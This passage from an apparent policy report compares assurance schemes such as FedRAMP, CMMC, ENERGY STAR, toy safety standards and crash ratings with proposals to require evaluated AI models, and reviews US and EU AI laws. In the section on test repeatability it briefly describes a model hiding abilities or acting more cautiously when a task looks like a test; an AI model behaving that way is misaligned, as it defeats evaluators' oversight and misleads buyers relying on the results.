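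The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had a different criticism that applies to AI as well. She said the scheme should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments made at a single point in time, especially given the threat from advanced AI. A contractor's network can change considerably between audits, but a model that its developer updates every few months changes even faster, and a buyer might learn very little from a certificate for the old version.

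By late October the task force had set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon over the suspension in December, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking. If the firm wins, the department may have to use a public procedure to drop any requirement it adopted through one. That would make formal rules considerably harder to abandon than the July memo implied.

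CMMC therefore supports only part of Tillipman's life cycle. An information-handling policy became a contract condition, as she says, but contractors narrowed it and then got its central feature suspended four months before it was due to start, after about seven years of preparation. A requirement for evaluated models could face the same shortage of testers. CAISI completed a little over 40 evaluations in its first 21 months. That pace may be enough for the handful of leading models, but it would fall far short if every version of every model in a federal product needed its own test.

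### ENERGY STAR

The Environmental Protection Agency launched ENERGY STAR in 1992 as a voluntary label, starting with computers and monitors. Manufacturers could put the label on products that used little enough power, or keep selling without it. Of the schemes that later became purchasing requirements, this one began most like CAISI's programme, because the government made producers an offer without requiring anything of buyers.

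In April 1993, a year after the ENERGY STAR label appeared, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12845, which directed federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the ENERGY STAR requirements. A 1999 order extended the preference to other energy-using products that saved money over their lifetime. Congress made this a legal requirement in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. An agency must now buy either an ENERGY STAR product or one that the Department of Energy has designated as efficient, unless it finds in writing that no suitable product is reasonably available or that an efficient one wouldn't pay for itself.

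This is the best precedent for the idea that a voluntary scheme can become binding on buyers, and the requirement took only a year and a presidential signature to begin. Two features made this easy. The label had a pass mark, so an agency could quickly tell whether a computer qualified. An efficient computer also lowers the agency's own electricity bill, which gave officials a verifiable financial reason for the rule. The clinics agency would get no comparable saving from a model that CAISI had tested for skill at attacking networks. The benefit would be a lower chance of some future harm, much of which might fall on other people.

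ENERGY STAR also shows the risk of tying a purchasing duty to a label that nobody checks. For years manufacturers largely vouched for their own products. In 2010 GAO's investigators invented companies and submitted 20 bogus products, and the programme approved 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. The programme then began requiring independent bodies to certify products, based on tests in recognised laboratories. By then, a statute had required federal buyers to prefer the label for about five years.

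### Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act deals with technology that people with disabilities can use, such as websites that work with a screen reader. Congress added it in 1986, but the first version had no effective enforcement and agencies paid it little attention. In 1998 Congress rewrote it to require agencies to buy accessible technology unless this would be an undue burden, direct a federal board to write technical standards, and let people with disabilities complain or sue. These duties took effect in June 2001.

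The law does not provide for accredited assessors or an official list of products that pass. A vendor usually fills in a form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, to describe how far its product meets each standard. An industry association created the form with GSA. The buying agency reads the completed form and can test the product itself.

Tillipman explains that other public bodies and private companies began asking for this modest paperwork too, because the federal baseline had become the norm across the market. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. A private hospital could then benefit from the standard, and later insist on it, even though no law applied it to the hospital's purchases.

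FedRAMP had nearly the reverse effect. By the programme's own account, its requirements had in effect forced providers to build separate government versions of their services, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones, and nearly every service it authorised in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years was one of these versions. Private customers couldn't buy them, so they gained little from the security reviews.

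An AI requirement could spread to private buyers or stay within government. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will normally sell the same underlying model to everyone, so an evaluation of that model would be relevant to the private hospital as well as to the clinics agency. This makes the Section 508 pattern more likely. But a developer can fairly cheaply give government customers different safeguards or separate hosting, and if the evaluation covered only that version, the hospital would learn less from it. The hospital would also need a document it could request. Section 508 produced a form that any vendor could send to any customer, whereas a developer that has been through CAISI's testing may have no document it can show.

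### The secure-software attestation

In 2020 hackers broke into federal networks through an update to SolarWinds, a widely used network-management product. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to describe secure ways of writing software and OMB to make agencies comply. OMB's memorandum M-22-18 of September 2022 barred agencies from using software unless its producer had attested to following NIST's practices. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a common form for these attestations in March 2024. Agencies had to collect the form for critical software by that June and for other covered software by September.

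The scheme went from order to working requirement in about three years, much faster than CMMC, because producers mainly attested to their own compliance. They did not have to book an assessor, and the government had no certificates to issue. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter version in which CISA would check producers' evidence, but President Trump removed the stricter provisions in June.

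In January 2026, less than two years after the first attestation deadline, OMB ended the government-wide requirement by withdrawing M-22-18 in a new memorandum, M-26-05. Agencies may still ask for the attestation form but no longer have to, and each can choose how to check software according to the risks it faces.

This counts against the idea that an assurance framework will outlast the administration that created it once it becomes a requirement. The attestation requirement had a published standard, a common form and thousands of potential users, but it depended on an OMB memorandum, and the next administration needed only another memorandum to end it. That doesn't show attestation was useless, and some agencies and companies may well keep asking for the form because their procedures already include it.

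### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for household devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, baby monitors and thermostats. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for it in March 2024. Accredited laboratories would test devices against criteria based on NIST's work, and the label would carry a code linking shoppers to security information, including how long the manufacturer will supply updates.

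In January 2025, before any product carried the voluntary label, President Biden ordered the officials who write federal purchasing rules to start amending them so that vendors selling these devices to the government would have to label them by 4 January 2027. President Trump cut much else from the order in June 2025 but kept this provision and its date, even though the two administrations disagreed about software attestations.

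UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead the labelling scheme, withdrew in December 2025, after the commission had opened an inquiry into its links with China. The government then needed a new administrator with about a year left before the deadline. The deadline is still a presidential instruction to the officials who write purchasing rules. The requirement can bind vendors only once those officials have added it to the rules and contracting officers have added it to contracts. Even then, agencies can't buy labelled cameras until a working scheme has labelled some. Buyers may therefore not face a real requirement on 4 January.

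For AI, the mark is the clearest sign that a president can attach a purchasing deadline to a voluntary scheme very early. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary procedure for testing models but set no such deadline. The omission was probably deliberate, because the industry had fought hard over whether the procedure would stay voluntary, but the White House could add a deadline later without asking Congress.

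### The schemes compared

The table gives the route each scheme took and its position in December 2026.

| Scheme | Starting point | Step that made it binding | Who had to comply | Time between | Cost or backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | OMB memorandum, 2011 | The same memorandum; Congress added a statute in 2022 | Agencies, and through them cloud providers | None; 11 years to the statute | $300,000 to $3.7 million per provider; nearly 90 services waiting in late 2024 |
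| CMMC | Order on controlled information, 2010 | Defence contract rule, 2025; outside certification suspended in July 2026 | Defence contractors | 15 years | About $593,800 with outside assessment; about 100 assessors |
| ENERGY STAR | Voluntary label, 1992 | Executive order, 1993; statute, 2005 | Agencies | 1 year; 13 years to the statute | Agencies are exempt where the product wouldn't pay for itself |
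| Section 508 | Statute with no effective enforcement, 1986 | Rewritten statute, 1998, in effect from 2001 | Agencies, and through them technology vendors | 15 years | Vendors document their own products |
| Secure-software attestation | Executive order, 2021 | OMB memorandum, 2022; first deadline in June 2024; withdrawn in January 2026 | Agencies, and through them software producers | 3 years to the first deadline | Producers mostly signed for themselves, so no queue for assessors |
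| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary label, 2024 | Purchasing deadline of 4 January 2027, which still depends on contract rules | Vendors of household devices to agencies | Nearly 3 years, if the date holds | Lead administrator withdrew in December 2025 |

Congress wrote the purchasing duties for FedRAMP, ENERGY STAR and Section 508 into statute, and all three are still law. Officials have suspended CMMC's outside certification and withdrawn the software attestation, both of which depended mainly on executive action. Six schemes are too few to prove much, and Congress may prefer to legislate for schemes that already work. Still, a requirement to buy evaluated models would be fairly easy to remove if it began with an executive order, and a developer might reasonably wait to see whether it lasted.

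### What AI evaluation has and lacks

FedRAMP has a published standard, accredited assessors, a list that buyers can consult and a legal hook. A legal hook is a law, order or contract term that requires someone to use the scheme. ENERGY STAR has had all four since it introduced independent certification. The other schemes are less complete. Section 508 has no accredited assessors or official list, and CMMC results are kept in a government database that is open to contracting officers but not to the public. The only features shared by every scheme that bound buyers or their suppliers are a published standard and a legal hook.

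AI evaluation has no published standard that a model can pass or fail, because CAISI sets no pass mark and the NSA's threshold is classified. This is Tillipman's main criticism. She writes that FedRAMP became a requirement based on a public baseline, while the June framework would become one based on a secret baseline. Proof that a model had been tested would be much less useful to a buyer than the ENERGY STAR label was to computer buyers in 1993.

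The government also does not accredit outside laboratories to test frontier models on its behalf. The auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord work for the companies, and the Accord sets no accreditation standard for them. CMMC shows that accreditation brings costs and queues, and that suppliers who resent them can get the program suspended. But without accredited laboratories, a developer that CAISI hasn't invited has nowhere else to get its models tested on the government's behalf.

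Buyers can't look up which American models CAISI has evaluated because they have no list to consult. This gap would be the easiest to close, since a list of names, versions and dates would reveal no test questions. The list might embarrass developers whose models were missing, and a careless buyer could mistake it for a list of approved products, as FedRAMP's list shows.

The government also lacks a legal instrument requiring agencies to buy only evaluated models, but it has plenty of precedents to copy. VanRoekel's memorandum, Clinton's order on computers and the deadline for the Cyber Trust Mark show that a short White House document can be enough to start such a requirement. The president could issue a similar one for AI at any time. However, VanRoekel could give officials just 30 days to publish FedRAMP's baseline because NIST had already written the controls. If the White House ordered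 agencies to buy only evaluated models now, Dogwood couldn't find out what its model had to achieve or hire anyone authorised to test it.

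## Product safety standards that became law and ratings that did not

Most of the schemes in the previous section worked through the government's own purchases. Product safety law also affects private buyers, such as the hospital that wants a tool to summarise patient records. Suppose the hospital is furnishing a children's ward. The toys must meet a standard that was originally voluntary, but the legal duty falls on the companies that make, import and sell them. The electric floor polisher needs approval from a recognised laboratory, and the hospital itself breaks the rule if it uses an unapproved machine. The car that takes nurses on home visits has a government crash rating, which the hospital can ignore.

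AI evaluation could develop as the toy standard, the polisher's approval or the crash rating did. Strictly speaking, only the polisher's approval is a requirement for the buyer.

### The toy standard

The ASTM F963 standard sets safety requirements and test methods for toys, covering hazards such as sharp edges, small parts, magnets and noise. ASTM International, a private organisation, develops its standards with manufacturers, consumer groups and officials. Before 2009, a company could lawfully sell a toy that did not meet F963, as long as the toy met separate federal rules, such as those on lead paint.

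The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, has only limited freedom to replace a voluntary standard with its own rule. Since 1981, the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards* has required it to rely on a voluntary standard if following that standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. If the Commission makes both findings about an existing standard while writing a rule, it must stop writing the rule. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to write adequate standards and follow them, because doing so keeps the CPSC from imposing its own.

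A manufacturer might have to meet a voluntary standard to sell its goods in a large chain's shops. GAO reported in 2012 that nobody routinely tracked compliance with these standards, though people in the industry thought it was high. Manufacturers complied partly because they feared lawsuits and partly because retailers asked for proof of compliance. Large hospital groups could put the same pressure on AI suppliers if there were a document they could ask for.

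#### How Congress made it binding

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint or loose magnets. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which became law on 14 August 2008 after nearly a year of hearings and debate, according to ASTM's *Safer Children's Toys*. Congress adopted ASTM's existing toy standard, F963, instead of writing its own. Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory toy safety standards*, F963 as it stood on the day of enactment became a federal safety standard 180 days later, except for the section on flammability, an annex and anything that repeated existing federal rules. The Commission then had a year to assess how well the standard dealt with magnets, toxic substances and several other hazards, and another year to write stricter rules where they would reduce injuries further.

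Congress also required ASTM to notify the Commission when it revises the standard. The new version becomes law after 180 days unless the Commission finds within 90 days that it does not improve safety. ASTM sent notice of a revision on 23 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) records that the Commission asked for comments, received two, and voted 4–0 to publish the rule adopting the new version, which took effect on 20 April 2024.

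This procedure keeps the law up to date with little effort, but it gives a private organisation considerable influence over its content. In 2017 the Commission adopted a new version of ASTM's toy standard but rejected one clause that ASTM had added without a ballot. The clause would in effect have exempted push and pull toys from an 85-decibel noise limit. The 2023 version set a separate limit of 94 decibels for the noise these toys make as a child moves them, and the Commission accepted that this was as protective as the 2016 rules. If Congress adopted a private AI standard in this way, somebody in government would need the expertise to notice a similar clause.

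The toy law places its duties on suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that it is unlawful to sell, distribute or import a product that breaks one of the Commission's safety rules. Toys intended mainly for children 12 or under must also be tested by a laboratory that the Commission accepts, and the manufacturer or importer must certify that they comply, according to CPSC's *Toy Safety*. The hospital benefits from the standard without having to check any of this, but it loses the option of buying a cheaper toy that fails.

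#### Other standards that Congress adopted

Congress has also made private safety standards binding for other products. A 1990 law required automatic garage door openers made from 1 January 1991 to meet the requirements in UL 325, a private standard, for preventing a closing door from trapping someone. The law also called for a second protective feature by 1993. If the private body had not added one to its standard by June 1992, the Commission had to start writing its own rule. A law passed in July 2008 made an ASTM standard for child-resistant caps on petrol cans binding within six months. The 2008 toy law also required the Commission to turn voluntary standards for durable nursery products into rules that were substantially the same or stricter, covering at least two categories of product every six months.

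These laws could be short because they referred to existing documents that set the requirements for the product. Congress could not do that with a CAISI evaluation, which has no pass mark. Congress could instead follow the garage door law by giving a standards body a deadline to write a standard and ordering a regulator to act if the body missed it.

### Approved electrical equipment

The rule on the hospital's floor polisher grew out of fire insurance. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, more than 100,000 bulbs lit a display whose jute front frequently caught fire (Earley, 2021, *125 and Counting*). William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who had inspected electrical installations at the fair, then set up a laboratory with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two insurers' organisations. It ran its first test on 24 March 1894 (UL Research Institutes, *Our History*).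 The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, whose circled initials now appear on many electrical goods.

Insurers had good reason to pay for this work, because one group had found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it insured. Some companies wrote their own wiring rules, and by 1896 the country had five incompatible electrical codes. That March, 23 people met in New York to agree on a single code. They sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. The Code leaves the approval of equipment to its enforcer, who may be a public official, a property owner or an insurance company's representative.

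#### The employer's duty

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, requires employers to use approved electrical equipment. "Approved" usually means that a nationally recognised testing laboratory has found the equipment safe. The rules, in eCFR's *Subpart S—Electrical*, cover equipment installed or overhauled after 15 March 1972, almost 78 years after Merrill's first test. In 2009 OSHA listed 37 types of product that needed a laboratory's approval, and the requirement applied to the vast majority of private employers.

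OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) describes how a laboratory approves a product. The laboratory tests a sample against a published American safety standard. If the sample passes, the laboratory inspects the factory, certifies the product and lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on every unit. Inspectors then return periodically to make sure that new units are identical to the one that passed.

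A hospital violates its duty as an employer if it uses a polisher with a counterfeit mark, even if it believed the mark was genuine. The European CE mark alone doesn't satisfy the rule. If a technician modifies an approved machine, the approval lapses until a laboratory inspects the machine again.

If no laboratory handles a piece of equipment, the rule allows another federal agency, or a state or local authority that enforces the safety provisions of the electrical code, to inspect it instead. The manufacturer can determine that equipment built for a particular customer is safe, provided the employer keeps the test data and shows them to inspectors. A rule requiring evaluated AI models would need similar alternatives, or a hospital that commissioned its own summarising tool could not comply.

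OSHA also had to decide what counts as the product. A photocopier needs approval, but its factory-fitted fuses and resistors do not need separate approval. CAISI does nearly the opposite when it tests a model, because the model is a component of the summarising tool the hospital buys. Under OSHA's approach, a laboratory would test the finished tool, as GSA's clause lets agencies do.

#### What happens when a rule names the tester

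OSHA's early rules named UL and another laboratory, Factory Mutual, in 23 provisions, some of which accepted approval only from them. Rival laboratories said they lost business as a result. MET of Baltimore, one of these rivals, sued, and in 1983 OSHA agreed to keep working on a rule that would remove the names. MET went back to court when OSHA had not issued the rule, and in December 1987 a judge gave the Labor Department 120 days to finish it, as the Federal Register (1988) recounts. UL did not object to the change, and its representative had asked at OSHA's hearing for its name to be removed.

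The 1988 rule replaced the two names with a category that any laboratory could join. An applicant must show that it can do the tests, follow up in factories and the field, stay independent of manufacturers and employers, and handle complaints fairly. OSHA recognised the first laboratory in 1989, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

A rule requiring hospitals to use models "evaluated by CAISI" would repeat the original mistake in a worse form, because developers can't order a test from CAISI, whereas UL sold its services to manufacturers. The 1988 criteria would be a much better starting point.

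### Certified technology under the EU's NIS2 directive

European law already lets governments impose a similar duty on organisations that use computer systems. The European Parliament and Council's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), on cybersecurity, covers "essential" and "important" entities in sectors such as energy, banking and health. Article 24, reproduced in RGPD's *Use of European cybersecurity certification schemes*, lets member states require these entities to use particular technology products, services or processes that have a European cybersecurity certificate, whether the entities buy them or develop them themselves.

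Under the article, a government can therefore order a private hospital to use only certified technology of a certain kind. No American rule does this for AI. The European Commission can also specify, for the whole Union, which categories of entity must use certified products or obtain a certificate themselves. It has no deadline for doing so.

No member state is known to have imposed such a duty yet. Germany's implementing law, in force since December 2025, lets the government do so by ordinance, but that power alone does not require hospitals to change what they buy. The delay is likely due in part to a shortage of European schemes. The first, which covers products such as chips and smart cards, began to apply only in February 2025. Take-up of the certification framework has been limited, and the Commission wants new schemes to arrive faster.

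The EU has no certification scheme for AI models that a member state could make compulsory under article 24. A test report from the British institute or CAISI is not a European certificate, so a member state could not use the article to require such a report. If the EU created a scheme for AI models under the same framework, a government could make certification compulsory for hospitals without waiting for a new directive.

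### Crash ratings

The US New Car Assessment Program resembles AI evaluation in that a public body does the testing and a poor result does not stop a sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began the programme in the late 1970s, after Congress asked for crash information that buyers could use. It has given cars star ratings since 1993, and since September 2007 manufacturers have had to show the ratings on the window stickers of new cars.

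NHTSA's crash-test ratings supplement mandatory standards that every new car must meet. In the original frontal rating test, NHTSA drove cars into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour, while the mandatory test used 30. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a car had to absorb about 36% more energy in the rating test. A dealer could lawfully sell a car that passed at 30 and did badly at 35, but buyers could identify such cars from their ratings.

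NHTSA obtains the cars it tests from the market, much as CAISI can download an open-weight model. A car manufacturer therefore can't keep a bad result out of the public record by declining to take part, whereas the developer of a closed AI model can.

#### Whether the ratings changed anything

The evidence on car design is reasonably good. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, compared test scores with deaths in real head-on collisions. When a car with a good score hit one of similar weight with a poor score, the driver of the better car was about 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die. Scores had improved since 1979, and the risk of death for belted drivers in such crashes had fallen by a similar amount. By the mid-2000s nearly every new car earned four or five stars in the frontal test. NHTSA made its tests harder from the 2011 model year so that the stars would again separate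 good cars from ordinary ones.

Kahane's comparison shows that the test measured something that matters on the road. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the improvement, because manufacturers were also responding to new federal rules, competition and lawsuits in those years. But engineers had a published target stricter than the law, and designs moved towards it.

The effect of safety ratings on purchases is harder to establish. A car that gains a star has usually been redesigned, so it is also newer and often better equipped, and any rise in sales could come from those changes. Manufacturers evidently believe buyers care, since they advertise five-star results. Ratings can also improve designs even if few buyers look them up, as long as manufacturers expect a bad rating to embarrass them.

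Two later developments show that safety ratings can still lead to legal or purchasing requirements. NHTSA raised the speed of a mandatory frontal test with belted dummies from 30 to 35 miles per hour, phasing the change in from September 2007. A test originally used to inform shoppers thus became part of the legal minimum for manufacturers, nearly 30 years after the first ratings. In Australia, which has a separate rating programme, the federal government began in 2011 to require five stars for new passenger cars in its own fleet, although private buyers could still choose cars with fewer stars.

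The Australian rule is close to what a government might do with AI evaluations. It set a minimum crash-test score for official purchases, using results that were already public. This was possible only because the crash tests produced a score.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Anyone who expects AI evaluations to follow these examples is assuming that AI models, like toys, polishers and cars, stay the same after testing, cause harms that people agree on, and produce repeatable test results that buyers can see.

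#### Products that stay the same

A polisher stays the same after it passes its test, and the laboratory visits the factory to make sure that new ones match it. The toy rules depend on the date of manufacture, so a toy made in 2019 has to meet the 2017 version of the standard however long it is kept. But a developer can replace the model behind the hospital's tool overnight without the hospital doing anything. Under OSHA's approach to modified machines, each replacement would void the approval.

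This difference comes from how companies sell models, and it is avoidable. A file of model weights is easier to keep constant than a factory product because every copy is identical. A hospital can keep the tested version of an open-weight model for years if it runs the model on its own computers. If it rents a closed model instead, it could ask for a fixed version in its contract, but that version would last only until the developer retires it.

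Tests also go out of date quickly, and a contract can't prevent that. ASTM has revised the toy standard five times since the 2008 law, but the standard can still fall behind. The 2016 version covered toys that swell in water and can block a child's gut, but only those small enough to swallow when sold. Sellers then offered larger items with the same danger, and the standard did not cover these until 2023. AI tests go out of date even faster. Within months of the first model finishing "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, several others had finished it too. A law that required a particular AI test would need a revision procedure that takes much less than 180 days.

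#### Harms that people agree on

People agree that toys shouldn't choke children and polishers shouldn't electrocute cleaners, so disputes in product safety tend to be about the size of a limit, such as 85 or 94 decibels. With AI, people also disagree about which harms to test for. CAISI tests for hacking skill and knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, the drafters of GSA's contract clause worried about ideological content, and the hospital worries about a missing allergy. People probably agree most about cyber and biological weapons, where officials have concentrated their tests.

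Whether a published rating changes what people buy also depends on who gets hurt. Car buyers have a reason to act on crash ratings because they are protecting the people who will sit in the car. But if a model helps a stranger break into a power company, a hospital that bought the same model loses nothing, so even a clear cyber score is unlikely to change what hospitals buy. The case for a legal duty is stronger for this kind of harm. OSHA's rule fits the pattern, since the employer chooses the polisher that could shock the cleaner.

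But a duty on the buyer would be an indirect way to prevent a stranger's attack, because the attacker can rent the model whether or not the hospital does. A rule for developers, like the toy law, would address the danger at its source. A duty on hospitals makes more sense for failures that their own use can cause, such as wrong summaries or a tool that an attacker can hijack to reach the records.

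#### Tests that give the same answer

A crash test uses a fixed speed, a standard barrier and an instrumented dummy, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators therefore have to repeat their tests, and ten attempts are not many. Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). For the later model that finished it in 7 of 10, the range is about 35 to 93 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, the results suggest that the later model is better but don't establish it. Evaluators can narrow the ranges by running more attempts, which costs money but needs no new science. NHTSA usually crashes only one car of each model in a given test, so a rating can be useful without perfect statistics.

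A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Clues as simple as an artificial company name or a suspiciously tidy network might lead it to hide an ability or act more cautiously than it would at work. In 2015 American regulators exposed a similar problem in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. Regulators could respond by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI evaluators can similarly test the deployed system on realistic work, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue. Investigators could also look for the code Volkswagen used to detect tests, while an AI model may have no separate piece of code that does this.

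Manufacturers can also design for the test without deceiving anyone. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private American body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good scores on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Kahane's figures suggest that cars still tend to become safer when manufacturers improve them for a published test. But an AI model trained on the test questions may learn little beyond the answers, so evaluators have a good reason to keep their questions secret.

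#### Results that buyers can see

The product schemes publish their tests and show buyers the results, but the testing under Executive Order 14409 gives buyers nothing comparable. Anyone can read the toy safety standard, F963, for free in ASTM's online reading room. The laboratory's mark is on the polisher, and the stars are on the car's window. Results can be published even when the test questions must stay secret, just as a school can announce an exam's pass mark and publish the grades without releasing the paper in advance.

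There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, because a report explaining exactly how a model broke into a network could help attackers, while a report on a car's weak door pillar would help hardly any criminals. But that danger does not justify withholding every score, since the British institute has published success rates for a named closed model without including attack instructions.

Secrecy matters most for the two outcomes that involve the buyer. A law like the one for toys could work with confidential results, because a regulator would check the developer and the hospital would never need to see them. A rating like those from crash tests can't influence a purchase unless buyers can see it. A duty like the employer's can't work with confidential results either, because the hospital has no way to look up whether its model passed, while a safety manager can check the polisher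 for the mark.

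## Statutes and supervisors that could place the duty on buyers

Legislators could forbid employers to use an AI model that no recognised body has approved, as OSHA did with floor polishers. None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union does this. Most regulate the companies that train models. A few regulate organisations that use AI, but these mainly cover how the system is used and hardly address who tested the model beforehand.

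| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 | Is using an unevaluated model a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, articles 25 and 26 | Users of high-risk systems, and anyone who modifies one | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but public bodies may not use some unregistered systems |
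| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of automated decision tools | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Introduced in July 2026; not law | No |
| House bill on CAISI | The government | Approved by one committee in June 2026 | No |
| Senate bill on defence AI contractors | The Pentagon and its largest AI suppliers | Proposed in autumn 2026 | No |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1533 | The Pentagon | Law | No, but the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems |

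### State laws on large developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover a handful of companies. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue threshold. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California defines a catastrophe roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

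Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no earlier state law did, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

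A developer could obey all three laws without letting CAISI test a model. If it broke them, its customers would not be at fault. For example, a hospital in Sacramento can lawfully buy a summarising tool from a developer that never published the framework SB 53 requires.

The laws do give the hospital some documents to ask for. Under SB 53, a large developer releasing a new frontier model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. This is the nearest thing a buyer has to a public record of who tested an American model, but it is limited because the developer writes it and may redact it to protect trade secrets or public safety. A careful buyer would ask for the framework, the report on the exact version it is buying and, from 2028, the findings of the Illinois audit. It could also require the supplier, by contract, to send updated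 copies. As with the audits under the White House Accord, though, a developer that promised little could probably pass the Illinois audit with a dangerous model.

Small developers would suffer if buyers routinely asked for these documents. The company that makes Dogwood's excellent summarising tool may fall below the revenue threshold and have no framework, report or audit to show. Legislators exempted such companies to spare them the cost, but a purchasing officer working through a checklist might mark the documents as missing.

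### The EU AI Act's duties on users

The EU AI Act does regulate organisations that merely use AI, which it calls deployers. Article 26 covers deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
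- put a competent person in charge of overseeing the system;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant, where it controls them;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it seems dangerous;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months.

A private hospital could do all of this with an unevaluated model. The Act is stricter for public bodies. If a public hospital finds that a high-risk system it plans to use should be in the EU's database but isn't, it may not use the system. No other rule in these laws is closer to a condition on the purchase. But the provider registers the system itself and, for most of the listed purposes, also carries out the required assessment. The hospital would be checking only that the system had been registered, and the registration could rest entirely on the provider's own tests.

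Under Article 25, a buyer becomes a provider, with much heavier duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Suppose the hospital licenses a general chatbot to summarise records, and a manager later has it rank patients arriving in the emergency department. That purpose is high-risk, so the hospital must now produce the technical documentation, manage the risks and assess whether the system conforms to the Act. The original supplier normally has to help with information and access, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

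A hospital that becomes a provider will have to explain how accurate and secure its system is, so buyers have a reason to want good evidence, mainly of how the chatbot ranks patients.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hospital signing a three-year contract now can therefore expect the duties to take effect before the contract ends.

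The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, also bind developers. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models itself and to require developers to restrict or withdraw them. The United States has no equivalent compulsory evaluation. A buyer that retrains a model could in theory become its developer, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and no hospital will retrain a frontier model on that scale.

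### Colorado's retreat

Colorado once came closer than other states to a general duty on private users of AI. Its 2024 law would have required organisations to take reasonable care against discrimination when AI helped them make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. They would have had to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026.

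The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps rights for the people affected. An organisation must tell them that it is using an automated tool. If the decision goes against them, it must also explain the decision and let them correct their data and ask for a human review. A Denver hospital could use an unevaluated model for such decisions and still comply fully by sending the right notices and having a doctor review the decision.

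Even the abandoned version did not require a government evaluation. Colorado's experience mainly suggests that duties on users are politically hard to keep, because they fall on thousands of ordinary employers rather than a few technology companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Its three tiers of duties accumulate as a developer grows.

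| Developer | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a risk framework; register with the Commerce Department; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

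The verifier would be a private organisation, but unlike the auditors that six companies are hiring under the White House Accord, it would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce. It would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. CAISI's tests have no pass mark, but this one is so loose that two competent verifiers could weigh the same benefits and risks and reach opposite answers.

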